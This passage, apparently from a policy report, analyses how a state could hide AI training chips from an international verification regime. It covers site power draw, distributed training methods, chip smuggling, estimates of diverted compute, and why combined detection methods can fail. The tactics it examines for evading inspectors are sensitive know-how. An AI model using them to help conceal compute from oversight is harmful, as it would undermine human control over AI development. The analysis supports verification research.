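Even the single H100 site's 61 MW is not unusual for heavy industry. A steel plant that melts a million tonnes of scrap a year, at about 400 kWh per tonne, averages 46 MW. Bahrain's aluminium smelter uses 1.6 GW, 26 times as much as the H100 site. An inspector with only a regional electricity total would struggle to notice the site, though its cooling equipment might still reveal it. Outsiders learned about LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer, mainly from its operator. It draws 42 MW, almost exactly the IT power of 30,000 H100s.

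Based on a comparison in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, each of the ten smaller sites would use about as much electricity as 5,600 American homes. The report also cites an estimate that about 500 data centers worldwide have more than 10 MW of capacity. A 6 MW site would be smaller than any of these and could fit inside many of them.

Newer chips reduce the power draw further. The report assumes that performance per watt rises 1.6-fold a year, faster than the 1.26- to 1.40-fold in other estimates. At 1.6-fold, the 61 MW site would need only 6 MW after five years. At 1.37-fold, the rate of improvement from the H100 to Rubin, it would need 13 MW.

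However, splitting the chips among more sites gives inspectors more chances to find one, and every site needs a building, a grid connection and people to run it. If inspectors had only a 10% chance of finding each of the ten sites, and those chances were independent, they would find at least one 65% of the time. Losing one site would take away a tenth of the state's hidden capacity, but the discovery would also prove the violation and give inspectors a lead to the others.

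### How far has distributed training come?

Ten sites can do one large training run only if they can work together, and exchanging results after each training step normally requires very fast links. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 this way over home internet connections would take 5,000 years.

DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets each site train its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites combine their changes. This cuts communication by a factor of up to 500. On home connections the run would still take ten years, but a state could use much faster ones. Later versions also send these changes at lower precision, or only the most important ones.

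| Date | Project | What it trained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion parameters, over the internet | 38 minutes of computing for every 7 of communication |
| May 2025 | NVIDIA test | 340 billion parameters, two data centers | Sites 1,000 km apart worked together |
| April 2026 | Decoupled DiLoCo | Several models, on thousands of chips | About as good as ordinary training |
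| July 2026 | Agora | 8.6 billion parameters, over the internet | 63% of the efficiency of an H100 cluster |

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between large companies linking their own clusters and volunteers pooling hardware over the internet. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest volunteer run had taken about a thousandth as much computation as training the leading models. Computation for volunteer runs was growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models, but Epoch AI did not expect volunteer runs to catch up this decade.

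*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes 330 machines, most with consumer graphics chips, that trained a model in 40 days while machines kept joining and leaving. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per word fragment, the run took about 2.6 × 10^22 operations, less than half as many as INTELLECT-1 and about a four-thousandth of 10^26. The techniques are still improving. In November, *SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, 2026) reported a way of exchanging updates that kept training at nearly full speed when some connections temporarily slowed.

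A state with ten hidden sites would be more like a large company, and the evidence for that case is more worrying for inspectors. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* analyzes a hypothetical 10 GW training run at 23 sites on a 4,800 km fiber network. It finds that the distance would add at most 5% to the training time and less than 1% to the construction cost. Digging trenches for that much cable would attract attention, but a run of 10^26 operations would need far less cable.

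Companies also have ordinary reasons to improve the technology. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, describes a method meant to stop one broken chip from holding up all the others. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, splitting them into 16 loosely connected groups raised the share of time spent on useful work from 40% to 86%. The team used only thousands of real chips, so the result at full scale is a projection.

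Distributed training wastes some computation. Epoch AI cites a finding that with DiLoCo, going from one group to eight has the same effect as dividing the training computation by 1.5. Extending that trend to ten sites gives a factor of about 1.6. The 30,000 H100s would then need 157 days instead of 100, or the state could keep to 100 days by using 47,000 chips and 9.6 MW per site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* guesses that 20 sites might cost 30% more than one, and argues that a government set on cheating would accept the extra cost. That guess looks low compared with the DiLoCo trend, but the argument holds at either figure.

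Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out, because generating answers requires little communication between machines. In INTELLECT-2, more than 800 machines were used, and those generating answers used four times as much computing power as those updating the model.

These advances also weaken one proposed safeguard for declared chips. The same report suggests limiting the data connections between groups of, say, 128 chips, so that each group could serve users but could not easily train a model with the others. As training requires less communication between groups, the limit has to become tighter, and eventually it would interfere with permitted work.

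### Tracking chips instead of searching for sites

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends both tracking chips and searching for data centers, but expects tracking chips to be more reliable. One reason is that a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips if it already had the chips. Another is that searching for data centers would waste effort, since most have no AI chips and some run classified government networks. The paper cites an estimate that over 80% of data center electricity went to work other than AI. That share fell to about 65% in 2025 on the IEA's figures, but a search would still waste effort. Finally, tracking chips means watching far fewer places, since fewer than 20 factories are needed to make the world's AI chips.

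Efforts to track AI chips have a poor record so far. IFP's *The H20 Problem* reports that Huawei bought more than two million advanced chip dies through shell companies before the US government learned of it. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e of chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, or 3.3% of the capacity that chip makers had sold by then. But these failures happened under export controls, with no international inspectors in the factories and no register of owners. They are strong evidence that sales paperwork alone is not enough, but weaker evidence that a system that followed each chip would fail.

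If inspectors followed every chip made after an agreement from the factory to a declared site, a state would need a secret factory to get around them. Only one company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, though China already produces AI chips without them.

Existing chips are harder to trace, because inspectors would have to start from old sales records, some of which end with a dealer who has resold the hardware. At the current growth rate, about 62% of the world's AI computing capacity is less than a year old. A state that expected an agreement could divert chips in the year before it took effect, when most of the world's capacity was being sold.

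The hidden chips would gradually wear out, and if inspectors then controlled new production, the state could not replace them with more efficient ones. Better algorithms would partly make up for this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a 2024 estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a job that takes 30,000 H100s today would take about 1,100 in three years.

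### How much could escape?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled this kind of diversion for Plan A, a scenario it published in July 2026. In the scenario, the United States and China move nearly all their chips to data centers that both can audit. The model assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the agreement and that both governments are competent. According to the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, there is an 80% probability that China could then acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate was 1.5 million H100e, before allowing for the chance that someone detects the project.

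In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, so the interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e. Even the lower end is enough for about seven runs of 10^26 operations at once. The same shares of the 42 million H100e in September 2026 would be 42,000 to 590,000, close to the upper part of the MIRI researcher's guess.

The upper end may be too low. Smugglers seem to have brought more than twice that share of the world's capacity into China under existing controls, so the estimate holds only if the new measures work much better than the old ones. Many smuggled chips are probably in commercial data centers whose owners might declare them, which would reduce the hidden capacity. The AI Futures Project says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains very uncertain.

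How much hidden chips matter depends on the agreement. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) puts the hidden share at 1.5% and reports the group's calculation that a project of that size would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. A hidden project would probably stay behind under Plan A, because declared projects would keep advancing with far more hardware. If declared projects halted instead, as MIRI wants, a hidden project with the same chips could overtake them.

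### Combining the signals

Wasil and colleagues compare a set of detection methods to slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice covers the holes in the others. If the methods fail independently, the chance of catching a hidden site is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)

where each p is the chance that one method catches it. Suppose that over a year the chances are 40% for purchase records, 30% for insiders, 30% for satellite images and 20% for power data. Together they catch the site 76% of the time, although none of them does so even half the time alone.

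Detection is much less likely if one cause can defeat all four methods. Suppose that half of hidden sites are on military bases where none of the methods works. To keep the same averages, each method must detect the other sites at twice its average rate: 80%, 60%, 60% and 40%. Together they would catch 98% of those sites but none on the bases, or 49% overall, which is only slightly better than purchase records alone.

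In practice, several detection methods are likely to fail for the same reason. Analysts rarely find a data center in satellite images without a lead, so if purchase records and insiders don't provide one, the images may not help either. Purchase audits and customs checks could both miss chips that a state acquired before the agreement. Of the six approaches that Baker and colleagues consider most reliable, three depend on devices in or attached to the chips, so they can't monitor a cluster that lacks those devices. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence, and a small, loyal staff could weaken all of them.

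Adding methods also adds false alarms. If each of the four methods wrongly flags 5% of innocent sites, then among 500 data centers about 93 would be flagged by at least one. Inspectors could cut this number to about seven by visiting only sites that at least two methods flagged, but their chance of catching the hidden site would fall from 76% to 35%.

### How long did secret nuclear sites stay secret?

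Governments have hidden large technical projects before. The table lists five well-known nuclear cases, counting from about when the work began.

| Project | Time before exposure | How it came to light | In operation by then? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's enrichment program | About 9 years, to 1991 | A defector and inspections after the Gulf War | Partly |
| Natanz, Iran | About 2 years, to 2002 | An Iranian opposition group | No |
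| Al Kibar, Syria | About 6 years, to 2007 | Photographs from inside the building | No |
| Fordow, Iran | At least 2 years, to 2009 | Western intelligence agencies | No |
| Centrifuge hall at Yongbyon, North Korea | About 1.5 years, to 2010 | North Korea showed it to American visitors | Yes, by its own account |

Three of the five came to light before they started operating, which is encouraging for inspectors. People with inside access supplied important evidence in at least two cases, which supports the emphasis on whistleblowers. The Yongbyon case is probably the closest parallel to a hidden computing cluster, because North Korea installed the centrifuges in an existing building at a site that satellites had watched for decades, and outsiders apparently didn't know what was inside.

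The dates are only a rough guide, because intelligence agencies may have known about a site long before the public did. US officials said they had followed Fordow for years. The list also leaves out any site that is still secret, so the typical delay may be longer than it was for the listed sites.

A large AI cluster is easier to notice than a centrifuge plant because it uses more electricity and gives off more heat. But it is harder to distinguish from legitimate activity, because thousands of companies buy AI chips and put them in ordinary-looking buildings, while few buyers have a legitimate use for centrifuges. A cluster can also do its work much sooner than a centrifuge plant. In two years, about as long as Natanz stayed secret, 30,000 H100s could complete seven training runs of 10^26 operations each.
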